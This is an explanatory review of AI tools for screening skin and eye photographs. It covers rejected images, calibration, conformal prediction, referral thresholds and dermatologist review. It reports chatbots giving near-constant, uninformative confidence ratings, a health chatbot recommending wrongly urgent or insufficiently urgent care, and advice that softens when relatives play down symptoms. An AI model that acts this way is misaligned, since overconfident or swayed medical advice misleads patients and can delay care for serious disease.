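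A clinician may also be able to use a picture that software would reject. In the melanoma follow-up study, some blurred photographs were still good enough for a clinical decision. However, human review takes staff time, and some patients still need an examination. A clinician interviewed for *Perspectives and Experiences of Patient-Led Melanoma Surveillance Using Digital Technologies* described an unnecessary clinic visit caused by a patient's poor pictures.

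After rejecting a photograph, a tool would sensibly ask about urgency, give a specific instruction, allow two or three retakes, and then offer human review or an appointment. No trial has compared this sequence with the alternatives, so the limit of two or three retakes is a judgement.

### Why a rejection is not an all-clear

A rejected photograph is not reliable evidence of whether the person is healthy. Eye screening provides good evidence of this because many patients with unreadable images are examined again later. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first images were unreadable. At their next screening, 10.0% had retinopathy and 28.4% still had unreadable images. Some of the disease may have developed between screenings, but a message at the first visit implying "nothing found" would have been unjustified.

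Sometimes the disease itself makes a photograph hard to read. In an Indian study, *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, human graders couldn't read the images of 50 eyes, and 21 of those eyes had cataracts, which cloud the lens. The software classed 99.5% of all the eyes in the study as readable. Some melanomas have little or no pigment, so an app that can't find a lesion must not report that the skin is normal.

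A rejected photograph isn't evidence of disease. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* checked the records of 799 American Indian and Alaska Native patients who had an eye examination after an unreadable image. Sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common among them than among other patients.

Grading a poor image can create false reassurance. In Kenya, a retina specialist judged 105 images unreadable, but a less specialised grader read 46 of them and rated 34 as free of disease, according to *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening by ophthalmic clinical officers*. Those ratings may have been right, but the specialist could not see enough in the images to confirm them. The software described in *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* also grades every image, even when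 it asks for a new picture because the quality is low.

After rejecting a photograph, an app should give no diagnosis or risk rating. It could say, "We could not assess this photograph. This does not mean the spot is harmless." The app should also save the result as "not assessed", so that nobody later mistakes a blank result for a low-risk one. A green tick for good picture quality could also be mistaken for a low-risk result if it appears where the app usually shows its medical advice.

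### Intimate photographs and abuse filters

A filter for nudity or child abuse may reject a medical photograph even if the picture is clear. This could affect many users of skin tools, since the groin was among the most commonly photographed areas in the ImageQX collection.

In the best-known case, a San Francisco father photographed his toddler's swollen penis in February 2021, and a nurse asked the family to send pictures before a video appointment, according to the New York Times article *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022). Google's software flagged the photographs as possible child abuse, and the company disabled the father's account. The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father* reports that the police investigated for nearly ten months and concluded that no crime had occurred.

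A father in Houston had a similar experience after a paediatrician asked for photographs of his son. His phone automatically backed them up to Google Photos, according to Gizmodo. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices* reports that neither father recovered his account. Google's human moderators had made the same mistake as the software and judged the pictures to be violations.

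These cases don't show how often such errors happen. Google filed more than 600,000 reports of child abuse material in 2021 and disabled more than 270,000 accounts (IAPP, *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos*, 2022), but those totals don't separate mistakes from real abuse.

A medical app can use its own camera screen and keep pictures out of the phone's photo library, which reduces the risk that automatic backup will copy them. If a filter blocks a photograph, the app should tell the user that it could not accept the picture and offer an appointment. It shouldn't ask a parent to keep retaking an intimate photograph of a child.

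### Faces and other people

To protect privacy, an app can crop the picture around the lesion, check that no one else is visible, and show the user exactly what it will send. This is better than blurring every face, which would also hide many of the lesions that people want assessed. In the SkinVision study, 16 of the 50 lesions were on the head or neck.

Cropping protects other people's privacy only if the service doesn't keep the full picture. DermAI crops out much of the background before analysis but stores both versions. Keeping the full picture may be useful for research in a hospital, but a photograph taken at home could show a child in the background or a letter with the family's address.

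Where the quality check runs also affects privacy. TrueImage sends each attempt to a server, so a patient who needs four attempts uploads four photographs. ImageQX takes up only 15 MB and can run on a phone, which would let an app reject a poor picture without uploading it.

Mistaken abuse reports can also expose pictures of other people. EFF, a digital-rights group, reports that Google employees looked through all of the San Francisco father's photographs of family and friends after the software flagged the medical one.

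## Can a tool tell when its own diagnosis is unreliable?

A tool can detect some of its unreliable diagnoses. When researchers set aside the fifth of skin pictures for which a group of networks gave its least certain diagnoses, they removed almost three quarters of the group's errors. The confidence ratings that chatbots give with their diagnoses are much less useful because they hardly vary from one patient to the next. Every method misses some confident mistakes, which are the ones a patient is most likely to believe.

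### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a tool's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a tool is well calibrated, 80% of the diagnoses it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers check this by grouping diagnoses by confidence and counting the correct ones in each group, as in this table of 1,000 invented diagnoses.

| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Right | Share right | Gap |
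|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 400 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 300 | 195 | 65% | 10 points |
| 55% | 200 | 100 | 50% | 5 points |

This tool's stated confidence exceeds its accuracy in every group. Its expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by each group's share of the diagnoses: 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 11.5 points.

The developer could fix this by displaying 80% wherever the tool now gives 95%, and correcting the other two levels in the same way. The tool would then be perfectly calibrated on these cases, but the top group would still contain the same 100 errors. A tool that gave every diagnosis a confidence of 69.5% would also be perfectly calibrated on these cases, but its ratings wouldn't help identify the wrong diagnoses.

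*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for real models answering questions about X-rays and other scans. For mid-sized models, a simple correction cut the calibration error of stated confidence from 42 points to 4 on open-ended questions. It did not change how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

### Answering only the more certain cases

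In selective prediction, a tool answers only if its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains. The invented tool has three possible thresholds.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Cases answered | Share of those answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100% | 30.5% |
| 75% | 80% | 25.6% |
| 95% | 50% | 20.0% |

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate against the share of cases the tool answers. If the tool's confidence is informative, the error rate falls as it answers fewer cases. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the curve is flat, and abstaining only reduces the number of people who get an answer.

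Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, drew such curves for classifiers that sorted skin lesions into malignant and non-malignant. They tested five ways of estimating uncertainty on 5,920 pictures from a mostly dermoscopic collection. The best was an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several separately trained networks and uses disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty. Its error rate was 7.4% on all the pictures and 2.5% after the researchers removed the most uncertain 20%. The ensemble had misclassified about 27% of the removed pictures, so a clinician who received them would find that most had been classified correctly.

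A single ordinary network ranked its answers by confidence almost as well as the ensemble did. The AUROC, here the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, was 0.881 for the single network and 0.889 for the ensemble. The ensemble's main advantage was better calibration, with an error of 1.3 points against the single network's 3.5.

On pictures that nearly all the methods got wrong, however, uncertainty fell, so a rule that refers only uncertain cases would miss these errors. The researchers also noticed that the non-malignant pictures with very low uncertainty almost all contained a clinician's measurement marker. A network that had learned to associate the marker with non-malignant lesions could label a lesion non-malignant with high confidence even though it had worried a clinician.

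Koole and colleagues did not test pictures unlike the training data, such as those a patient might take at home. The test set also had almost no cancers on dark skin, with three to six for skin types IV and V and effectively none for type VI. The error rate counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm equally, so we can't tell from the fall to 2.5% how many cancers remained among the confident answers.

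### Lists of diagnoses with a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible diagnoses that is longer when the classifier is less certain. *CutisAI* (2026) sets out the basic method for a skin classifier. For a 90% guarantee, it works like this:

1. The developer takes labelled photographs that were not used for training. For each one, the program subtracts the probability the classifier gave to the right diagnosis from 1, so a high score means the classifier did badly.
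2. The program finds the cutoff that 90% of these scores do not exceed, with a small adjustment for the size of the sample.
3. For a new photograph, it lists every condition whose score, 1 minus its probability, is no higher than the cutoff.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.85, so a condition needs a probability of at least 15% to be listed. For the mole on the woman's calf, the list would include benign mole (66%) and seborrhoeic keratosis (24%) but not melanoma (10%). With a cutoff of 0.92, it would include all three conditions, which are the only ones the classifier can name.

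The list will contain the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time, on average, provided that new patients come from the same population as those used for calibration. This holds even for a poor classifier, which produces longer lists. But the average can hide failures on particular diseases. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) tested the method on seven skin conditions. The lists met the target overall but fell short of it for melanoma and every other condition except ordinary moles.

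The guarantee can also fail when the mix of diseases changes. Suppose the lists include the right diagnosis for 95% of moles and 70% of melanomas, and melanomas make up 20% of the calibration photographs. The overall figure is 90%. In a clinic where half the lesions are melanomas, it falls to 82.5%. Among home users, where perhaps 1% of lesions are melanomas, it rises to almost 95%, but the lists still leave out melanoma for three in ten people who have it.

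A change in the pictures themselves can have the same effect. When Mehrtens and colleagues tested tissue slides from hospitals outside the training data, the lists no longer met their target. Recalibrating on 1,000 pictures from the new hospitals fixed this, but a company whose users send photographs from many countries and phones would need labelled pictures from all of them.

Calibration can't add a disease that the classifier doesn't cover. In the ModelDerm test where about a tenth of patients' photographs showed conditions outside the app's range, even a list of every condition it covered would have included the correct diagnosis for only just under 90% of the photographs. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that, conversely, a tool can reach a 90% average by including the correct diagnosis for every familiar case and missing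 it for every unfamiliar one.

Some methods partly address this problem. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) cites earlier work by Lu and colleagues, who maintained coverage across demographic groups of dermatology patients by calibrating separately for each group. That requires enough labelled photographs of each group, which are hard to find for melanoma on dark skin. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) recovered some of the lost coverage without new labels. Their method produced longer lists, and they tested it only on handwritten digits and small everyday pictures.

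Mehrtens and colleagues advise against trusting the tool just because its list has only one diagnosis, since the 90% guarantee applies to all lists together, not to short lists alone.

### Chatbots that nearly always rate themselves four out of five

Most chatbots don't show users probabilities, but users can ask for a confidence rating instead. In their test on the SCIN photographs, Dolphin and Knowles asked three models to rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. They analysed the ratings on all 318 cases that the three dermatologists had considered gradable.

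The average rating for a model's leading diagnosis was between 4.1 and 4.2, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 0.5. Dolphin and Knowles used the dermatologists' average confidence in their own leading diagnoses to measure how hard each case was. The correlation between the model's confidence and the dermatologists' was 0.05 for GPT-4o mini, 0.08 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

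Suppose an app refers people to a clinician when the chatbot's confidence rating is low. Most leading diagnoses must have been rated 4, so a rule of "refer below 4" would refer hardly anyone, while "refer below 5" would refer most people, and there is no threshold in between. Finer ratings wouldn't help if they were still almost unrelated to difficulty, because a rule that referred 20% of patients would refer only about 20% of the difficult cases.

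Diagnoses rated 5 matched at least one dermatologist's list more often than those rated lower, but still only 67% of the time for Gemini and 47% for GPT-4o mini. This comparison includes second and third choices, so a model that simply rates its first choice above its third would produce the same pattern, even if its ratings were no higher for the patients it diagnosed more accurately.

A case that dermatologists find hard isn't necessarily one that the chatbot gets wrong, and the SCIN labels aren't enough to establish which answers were wrong. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence thresholds more directly, by asking eight models whether each slice of a brain scan showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. On slices from patients treated for brain tumours, no threshold kept any model's error rate at or below 5%, even though the researchers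 chose the thresholds after seeing the results. With the error limit raised to 10%, one model could answer 24.4% of the slices and the others at most 2.5%.

Gemma-4-12B, the model that did best at the 10% limit, had an average confidence of 97% when it reported an abnormality and 90.5% when it reported none. Both averages were the same for right and wrong answers. The rating therefore depended on which answer the model gave and contained almost no information about whether that answer was correct. If a skin chatbot behaved the same way, a confidence threshold would mostly refer people according to the diagnosis they had received.

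Testing on healthy people can hide this problem. InternVL2.5-8B had an error rate below 5% on healthy volunteers without abstaining, but it detected only 42% of the abnormal slices from patients. A company that judged a skin tool mainly on harmless moles could be misled in the same way.

### Confidence when the picture is damaged

A blurred or noisy picture should lower a tool's confidence. In *MedQ-Deg*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested this on 40 models with 24,894 questions about medical pictures. They used 18 kinds of image damage, such as blur, noise and motion. Radiologists set two levels for each kind. Mild damage left the diagnostic features intact, and severe damage made diagnosis difficult but still possible.

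The researchers did not ask the models how confident they were. They put each question to a model ten times and measured how much the answers agreed:

confidence = 1 − H / log K

Here H is the entropy, which measures how spread out the answers are, and K is the number of options. With four options, ten identical answers give a confidence of 100%, and nine identical answers and one different one give 77%.

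Accuracy fell as damage to the pictures increased, but confidence stayed high, so the gap between them widened for every model. The paper calls this a collapse in accuracy, which is too strong for the typical model. Across the 40 models, accuracy averaged 58.8% over mild and severe damage, only 3.6 points lower than on clean pictures. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because confidence was measured by agreement between answers, which doesn't estimate the chance that they are right. The gap's growth is better evidence than its size that the models failed to adjust to worse pictures.

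The models in that test had to choose an answer. Hao and Floresca's *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) added an "I don't know" option. The researchers took cases that a model had answered correctly and confidently from the clean picture, then added noise or blur in steps until the picture was completely black.

Of the three models tested, only MedGemma had enough such cases to follow through the whole process. Ovis abstained on almost every clean picture in two of the three collections, and LLaVA-Med mostly gave the same letter whatever the picture showed.

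Hao and Floresca defined the breaking point as the first level of damage at which the share of answers that were both confident and correct was no higher than a program would score by always naming the most common category. The table shows how MedGemma behaved at that point.

| Pictures | Damage | Still answered | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermoscopic pictures of skin lesions | Noise | 100% | 64% |
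| Dermoscopic pictures of skin lesions | Blur | 100% | 65% |
| Photographs of the back of the eye | Noise | 65% | 38% |
| Photographs of the back of the eye | Blur | 16% | 9% |
| Radiology images | Noise | 84% | 17% |
| Radiology images | Blur | 87% | 20% |

The paper counts every continued answer as a mirage, even a correct one based on what is still visible, so its rates aren't comparable with those for missing pictures. The rates also depend on how the breaking point is defined. With a different reference for the most common category, the rate for blurred eye photographs rose from 16% to 72%, while the skin rates stayed at 98% or higher.

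Checking the probabilities MedGemma gave to its options would have caught only some of the errors. Beyond the breaking point, it still put most of the probability on one option (low entropy) in 78.5% of its wrong answers on blurred skin pictures.

### What MedGemma's activations reveal

Hao and Floresca also examined MedGemma's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a picture and a question. They trained a simple program, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether MedGemma would answer or abstain at the breaking point. The probe's AUROC was between 0.895 and 0.994 on the eye and radiology pictures. They could not use the skin pictures because MedGemma never abstained on them at that point.

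The probe learned from whether MedGemma answered or abstained, and right and wrong diagnoses both counted as answers. Its high AUROC shows that the activations contain information about which of the two the model is about to do. This doesn't establish that the model can detect when an image shows too little, that the activations contain the true diagnosis, or that a probe could pick out the wrong answers.

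MedGemma's abstentions may also depend little on the picture. With all-black eye pictures, it always abstained when "I don't know" was the last option, and never when that option was first or in the middle. The probe may therefore have partly detected an effect of the option order. The researchers also didn't change the activations to see whether MedGemma's behaviour changed too, so the result doesn't establish what causes the model to abstain.

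### Repeated answers, ensembles and separate checkers

Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, asked a larger version of MedGemma to identify tissue in microscope pictures. It stated the same confidence for 96% of the pictures, and the AUROC of that confidence was about 0.5, no better than chance. An alternative to using stated confidence is to check whether the answer stays the same when the question is changed.

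Agreement between the answers from five versions of the prompt worked better. On a score that averages accuracy over different referral rates, it beat random selection by 0.12 on one set of pictures and 0.11 on another. One of the five prompts produced useful stated ratings, so the wording partly caused the original failure. A developer would have to recheck the ratings after every change to the prompt.

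A tool can also alter the photograph and check whether its diagnosis changes. *Mutual Colormap Dependence* (2026) measures how much a model's answers vary when the same biomedical image is shown in different colours. For skin, where colour is part of the evidence, small rotations or crops would be safer. If the app labels a mole "benign" one way up and "melanoma" the other, that is a good reason not to rely on either answer.

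These methods can all miss a mistake that a model repeats every time. The MedQ-Deg models often gave consistent answers even as their accuracy fell. Sinhal and colleagues cite a study in which a medical model gave almost perfectly consistent answers to reworded questions while barely using the image. Ensembles can also miss mistakes that their models share, as the confident errors on skin lesions show. They are also harder to apply to a commercial chatbot, since a developer would have to pay for several different models and decide which of their differently worded diagnoses agree.

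A separate checking model can use information that the stated rating leaves out. Byun and colleagues added a score for whether an answer seemed grounded in the picture, which raised the AUROC of confidence by an average of 5.3 points. The model itself can also be retrained. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained a small MedGemma model to give better ratings, partly by using black pictures. Its average calibration error fell from 42 points to 16. On the hardest of the three question sets, however, the AUROC was 0.51, so the ratings were lower but still didn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

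*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) makes the most demanding comparison. It tests nine confidence measures on five models and calculates what share of answers a clinic could accept without review while being statistically sure that no more than 20% of them were wrong. On questions about X-rays and scans, the best measure, based on the probabilities of the words in the answer, would let a clinic accept 11.5% of answers across the five models together. Averaging confidence over ten paraphrases would allow 3.6%, and asking the model to rate its own answer would allow none. On pathology images, none of the nine measures would let a clinic accept any answers without review.

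A single threshold had to work for all five models, which differed greatly in accuracy. With separate thresholds, each of the three most accurate models could answer about half of the X-ray and scan questions. Using 1,000 labelled examples from the same collection, half to train a checker and half to set its threshold, also raised the share accepted across the five models from 6.8% to 37.6%. With only 500 examples and one strong model, it was better to use them all to set the threshold.

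An error rate of 20% would be far too high for telling people that a mole is harmless. With a 5% limit, Khanmohammadi and colleagues could not certify any answers, with or without the extra training. Accepting every answer with a confidence of at least 80%, which requires no labelled examples, exceeded even the 20% limit in 12 of the 28 combinations of model, question set and checker where any answers were accepted. A skin app would therefore need its own set of users' photographs, labelled with diagnoses that clinicians had confirmed.

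## When should a tool send someone to a clinician, and do people follow its advice?

A tool should send someone to a clinician when the chance of serious disease is high enough to justify the visit, even if the most likely diagnosis is harmless. For a possible melanoma, a 1% to 3% chance may be enough. The tool also needs rules that still work when its diagnosis is wrong, such as referring anyone whose mole is changing. Researchers have little direct evidence on how many people follow the advice. In Google's randomised survey, a list of likely diagnoses helped people name a skin condition but hardly improved their choice of what to do next.

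### The chance of disease that justifies a visit

Let p be the chance that someone has a serious disease. C is the cost of a needless visit, including time, money and worry, and M is the extra harm from missing a case instead of catching it. If a tool refers everyone with this chance of disease, needless visits cost an average of (1 − p) × C per person. If it refers nobody, missed cases cost an average of p × M. Referral is better when:

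p × M > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging gives the referral threshold:

p > C / (C + M)

If a missed case is 99 times as bad as a needless visit, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%.

The classifier gave the mole on the woman's calf a 10% chance of being melanoma. If a needless visit counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed melanoma as 99, the expected harm is 0.10 × 99 = 9.9 if she stays home and 0.90 × 1 = 0.9 if she is referred. The tool should therefore refer her, even though it ranks a benign mole first at 66%. It should also add up the chances of all the serious diseases on its list. If melanoma and another equally dangerous cancer each had a 0.6% chance, their combined 1.2% would exceed the 1% threshold for referral, although neither would alone.

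This approach dates back at least to *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which derived one threshold for testing a patient and another for treating without a test. In an ovarian cancer example from *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) estimate that death or severe illness follows in 95% of missed cases, 15% of detected cases and 5% of unnecessary operations. Missing a case therefore raises the risk of death or severe illness by 95 − 15 = 80 percentage points, and the threshold for surgery is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%.

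In their data, the threshold that produced the fewest errors was much higher, at 31%. Choosing it means counting a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally bad. Lowering the threshold from 31% to 6% raised sensitivity from 88% to 98% and reduced specificity from 85% to 61%. A developer who tunes a skin app to give as many right answers as possible also counts these two errors as equally bad, perhaps without noticing.

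The formula also needs a roughly correct probability. Chatbots that rate nearly every diagnosis four out of five don't provide a probability that can be compared with the 1% threshold.

### Who decides how bad a missed cancer is

In England, a NICE committee made this judgement for family doctors (GPs) in 2015, when it set a 3% risk threshold for most urgent cancer referrals after weighing the expense and clinical downsides of referring more people. Few of NICE's earlier recommendations had used a threshold below 5%. By the formula, a 5% threshold implies that a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless referral, and a 3% threshold implies about 32 times. For children, the committee set a lower threshold, but did not specify a number. *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* (Nicholson, Funston and colleagues, 2025) describes the 3% figure as a clinical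 consensus and argues for separate thresholds for different cancers, chosen by cost-effectiveness.

NICE's 3% threshold is for urgent investigation or referral to a specialist. An app usually sends people to a GP, which is a smaller burden, so its threshold should be lower. For example, if a missed melanoma counts as 99 units of burden, a GP visit as 1 and an urgent specialist appointment as 3, the threshold is 1% for the GP and about 3% for the specialist.

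NICE's percentage is also an average for everyone with a given symptom, and individual risks can be very different. In an example from Nicholson and colleagues, 9% of women with an abnormal blood test for ovarian cancer have the disease, but the risk is only about 1% for a woman whose result is exactly at the cutoff. A skin app could likewise give the same "high risk" rating to some people with a substantial chance of cancer and many with very little.

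For most apps, the company chooses the referral threshold, within whatever limits regulators set. It has some reason to refer too many people, since a missed melanoma could ruin its reputation, while patients, insurers or health services pay for the needless appointments. A company that sells its app to insurers as a way to reduce visits has reason to refer too few. Patients may prefer a different threshold from either company's. Wynants and colleagues point out that doctors and patients tend to value health outcomes differently, and that the patients' views ultimately matter more. A company could at least publish its threshold and how many needless visits it expects for each cancer found.

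### What extra referrals do to clinics

Skin clinics in England already see many people who turn out not to have cancer. NHS England's *FDS Activity and Performance by End Reason and Suspected Tumour, November 2025* (2026) shows that 61,539 people with suspected skin cancer were told that month whether they had it, and 3,469 of them (5.6%) did. The target is to confirm or rule out cancer within 28 days of referral, according to NICE's *Quality statement 2*. Clinics missed this target for 1,041 (30%) of the people who had skin cancer.

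O'Neill, Sharma and Shahidullah (2024) write in *Do suspected cancer pathway referrals to dermatology meet the NICE criteria* that the growth in urgent referrals is overwhelming services. SW Londoner reports that the average wait for a dermatology appointment in London rose from six weeks in 2014 to 14 weeks in 2026.

Staff shortages contribute to these waits, and the figures don't show how many patients came because of an app. But in a clinic that is already full, a needless referral can delay treatment for someone who has cancer. Wynants and colleagues therefore suggest counting false positives as more harmful where waiting lists are long, which raises C in the formula and therefore the threshold.

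In *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection*, a Dutch insurer study of SkinVision, Smak Gregoor and colleagues estimated that the extra care cost €2,567 for each additional person found to have a cancer or precancerous lesion, including €1,843 spent on benign lesions. They estimated that the total would have been €1,119 with a perfectly accurate app. GPs performed 75 biopsies and excisions per 1,000 app users, compared with 34 per 1,000 similar non-users. Some of that difference probably reflects how worried the users already were.

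### Rules that do not depend on the diagnosis

A referral threshold can't protect someone with melanoma if the tool puts the probability of melanoma at 0.1%, so a tool should ask about warning signs and act on the answers whatever the photograph suggests. First Derm's rule of referring anyone whose list of suggested diagnoses includes melanoma is useful, but it fails if the software omits melanoma.

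For pigmented spots, NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2015), last updated in April 2026, gives GPs a scoring system that an app could adapt. A change in size, an irregular shape and irregular colour score two points each. A diameter of at least 7 mm, inflammation, oozing and a change in sensation score one each. A suspicious mole with three or more points needs an urgent referral. If the woman's mole has grown and is now 8 mm across, it scores three, and she needs an appointment even if the classifier gives a 99% probability that it is benign.

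A mole that has grown but has no other feature on the checklist scores only two points. An app can reasonably be more cautious and refer people to a GP for any change or bleeding, because the GP can then apply the full checklist. NICE also tells doctors to consider urgent referral for any spot, pigmented or not, that suggests nodular melanoma, a raised form of the disease.

The table gives example rules for a wider range of photographs. The rules on fever and eye pain follow general emergency practice, and the others adapt NICE's cancer guideline.

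| What the person reports | Why it matters | What the tool should advise |
|---|---|---|
| A mole that is changing or bleeding | It may be melanoma | See a GP soon |
| Unexplained pinpoint spots of bleeding under a child's skin | They can be a sign of leukaemia | Get medical help immediately |
| An unexplained mouth ulcer that has lasted more than three weeks | It may be oral cancer | See a GP or dentist soon |
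| A rapidly spreading rash with fever | It may be a dangerous infection | Get emergency care |
| Eye pain with loss of vision | Delay can cause permanent damage | Get emergency care |
| Persistent worry about a child's symptoms | Parents may notice what a doctor or photograph misses | Book an appointment |

SkinVision asks about symptoms, but in the insurer study the answers did not automatically change the risk rating. The app classified 8,490 of 64,128 assessments (13%) as "low risk with symptoms", and the researchers counted these as low risk. Under a warning-sign rule, the app would have advised users in this group who reported bleeding or change to see a doctor.

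It's less clear whether a tool needs special rules for people at high risk. In NICE's evidence, only age and, for lung cancer, smoking significantly affected how likely symptoms were to mean cancer, so NICE gives mostly the same advice regardless of other risk factors. But that advice is for people who already have symptoms, and an app also rates spots that cause none. For those spots, a previous melanoma or an organ transplant should make a low-risk result less reassuring.

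Smak Gregoor and colleagues suggest offering the app mainly to people at higher risk of skin cancer, because a larger share of its warnings would be correct. They don't yet have evidence that this works. Among people with a history of skin cancer or precancerous lesions, app users had fewer skin cancer claims than similar non-users.

A low-risk result should also come with a date for checking again. NICE advises doctors to tell patients which symptoms to look out for and when to return, and to consider a review for anyone who has a worrying symptom but doesn't qualify for referral. SkinVision describes its low-risk advice as "continue monitoring". A more useful message would include what to look for, when to check again, and advice to see a doctor sooner if the spot changes.

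### Letting fixed rules choose the advice

A chatbot can follow such rules if software, rather than the model, makes the final decision. *ALLMTS* (2026) describes a telephone triage system in which a language model selects one of the guidelines that nurses use and answers the guideline's questions from notes about the caller. The first "yes" determines the advice. The researchers tested the system on 566 invented cases. On one subset, ALLMTS recommended overly urgent care at most 2% of the time, compared with up to 50% for chatbots and other baseline systems.

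*Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) takes a similar approach with 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. In simulated conversations, the right flowchart was among the system's top three 95% of the time, and the system interpreted patients' answers correctly at 99% of the steps. These are good results, but interpreting every answer correctly doesn't help if the system is following the wrong flowchart. Both systems also worked from text, and real patients leave out more information than simulated ones.

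Advice that a chatbot writes freely is easier to sway. In a test of ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, researchers wrote 60 cases and varied the details to produce 960 replies. Lin reports in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* that the chatbot recommended care that was too urgent for 65% of the non-urgent cases and not urgent enough for 52% of the emergencies. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that in borderline cases, the odds of a change in the advice were about 12 times higher when friends or relatives played down the symptoms. Most changes were towards less urgent care.

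*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) reports OpenAI's objection that the test didn't represent how people use ChatGPT. The chatbot did recognise textbook emergencies. But a rule that sends everyone who reports eye pain and loss of vision to emergency care gives the same advice whether or not a relative thinks the symptoms are nothing serious.

### Review by a dermatologist

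In the insurer study, dermatologists checked every SkinVision picture within 48 hours. If they disagreed with the software, they could tell the user to see a doctor urgently, see one within four weeks, stop worrying and monitor the spot, or take another picture.

They raised 1,277 of the software's 45,990 low-risk ratings (2.8%) to high risk and lowered 5,098 of its 15,083 high-risk ratings (34%). Together, the changes cut the number of high-risk ratings by a quarter. The study has no biopsy results for individual pictures, so it can't show how many of the changes were right.

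The software's answer reached users first, so someone whose rating later changed to high risk could have spent up to two days believing the spot was low risk. They might also have missed the second message. An app could avoid this by holding back low-risk results until a dermatologist has checked them, although people would then wait longer for reassurance.

Human review also affects how people respond to an app's advice. Swain, Masic and colleagues (2026), in *Effect Of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients’ Trust*, showed 879 Dutch adults four imaginary app results each. On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust was 76.9 when the advice came from AI and a dermatologist and 65.7 when it came from AI alone. The odds that people intended to follow the advice were 1.7 times higher when a dermatologist was involved. For example, if 70% of people intended to follow advice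 from AI alone, about 80% would intend to follow advice from AI and a dermatologist.

The panel members, whose average age was 62, reported only what they intended to do about imaginary spots. The added trust also helps only if the advice is right, because a dermatologist who overlooks a melanoma could make a false low-risk result more convincing.

Some hospital services now let software clear patients without this review. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, reports that Skin Analytics' DERM does this across 18 NHS trusts. Clinic staff photograph lesions for DERM through a dermatoscope, so the rollout is not evidence that a phone app could safely do the same with pictures taken at home.

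### Naming a condition and knowing what to do

Google's randomised survey is the best evidence so far on how a photograph tool affects people's decisions. Its 2,345 participants saw real patients' photographs and medical histories and imagined that the cases were their own (Sayres and Liu, *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions*, 2026). All had looked for information about a skin problem in the previous year (Practical Dermatology, *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study*, 2026).

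The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. One used web searches or other familiar tools. Another saw three to seven conditions suggested by Google's AI, with textbook pictures and information about each. The third used the same screen with suggestions from a panel of dermatologists instead, to imitate an AI that was always right.

| Result | Usual tools | AI suggestions | Dermatologists' suggestions |
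|---|---|---|---|
| Named a correct condition | 8% | 23% | 36% |
| Chose the right next step | 60% | No significant improvement | 63.5% |

With the AI, 62% of people tried to name a condition, compared with 41% of those using their usual tools. Among those who tried, about 37% of the AI group were right, compared with 20% of the other group. But 30% of the AI group chose a less urgent next step than a dermatologist would have, compared with 27% of the other group, so slightly more of them might wait too long.

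Even perfect suggestions improved the choice of next step by only 3.5 percentage points. The tool deliberately gave no personal advice on what to do, so the survey doesn't show how people would respond to a clear instruction to see a doctor. The results suggest that improving the diagnosis alone won't improve triage much. HCPLive (2026) notes that Sayres and Liu work for Google and reported owning its stock.

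In an earlier study, 110 people used a Google app on their own skin problems and then all saw a clinician, so the study couldn't test whether the app changed who sought care. Participants relied heavily on whether their skin looked like the textbook pictures. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) also notes that people tend to anchor on an app's example images. Someone with an early melanoma could therefore choose the harmless condition whose picture looks most like their spot, even if melanoma is on the list.

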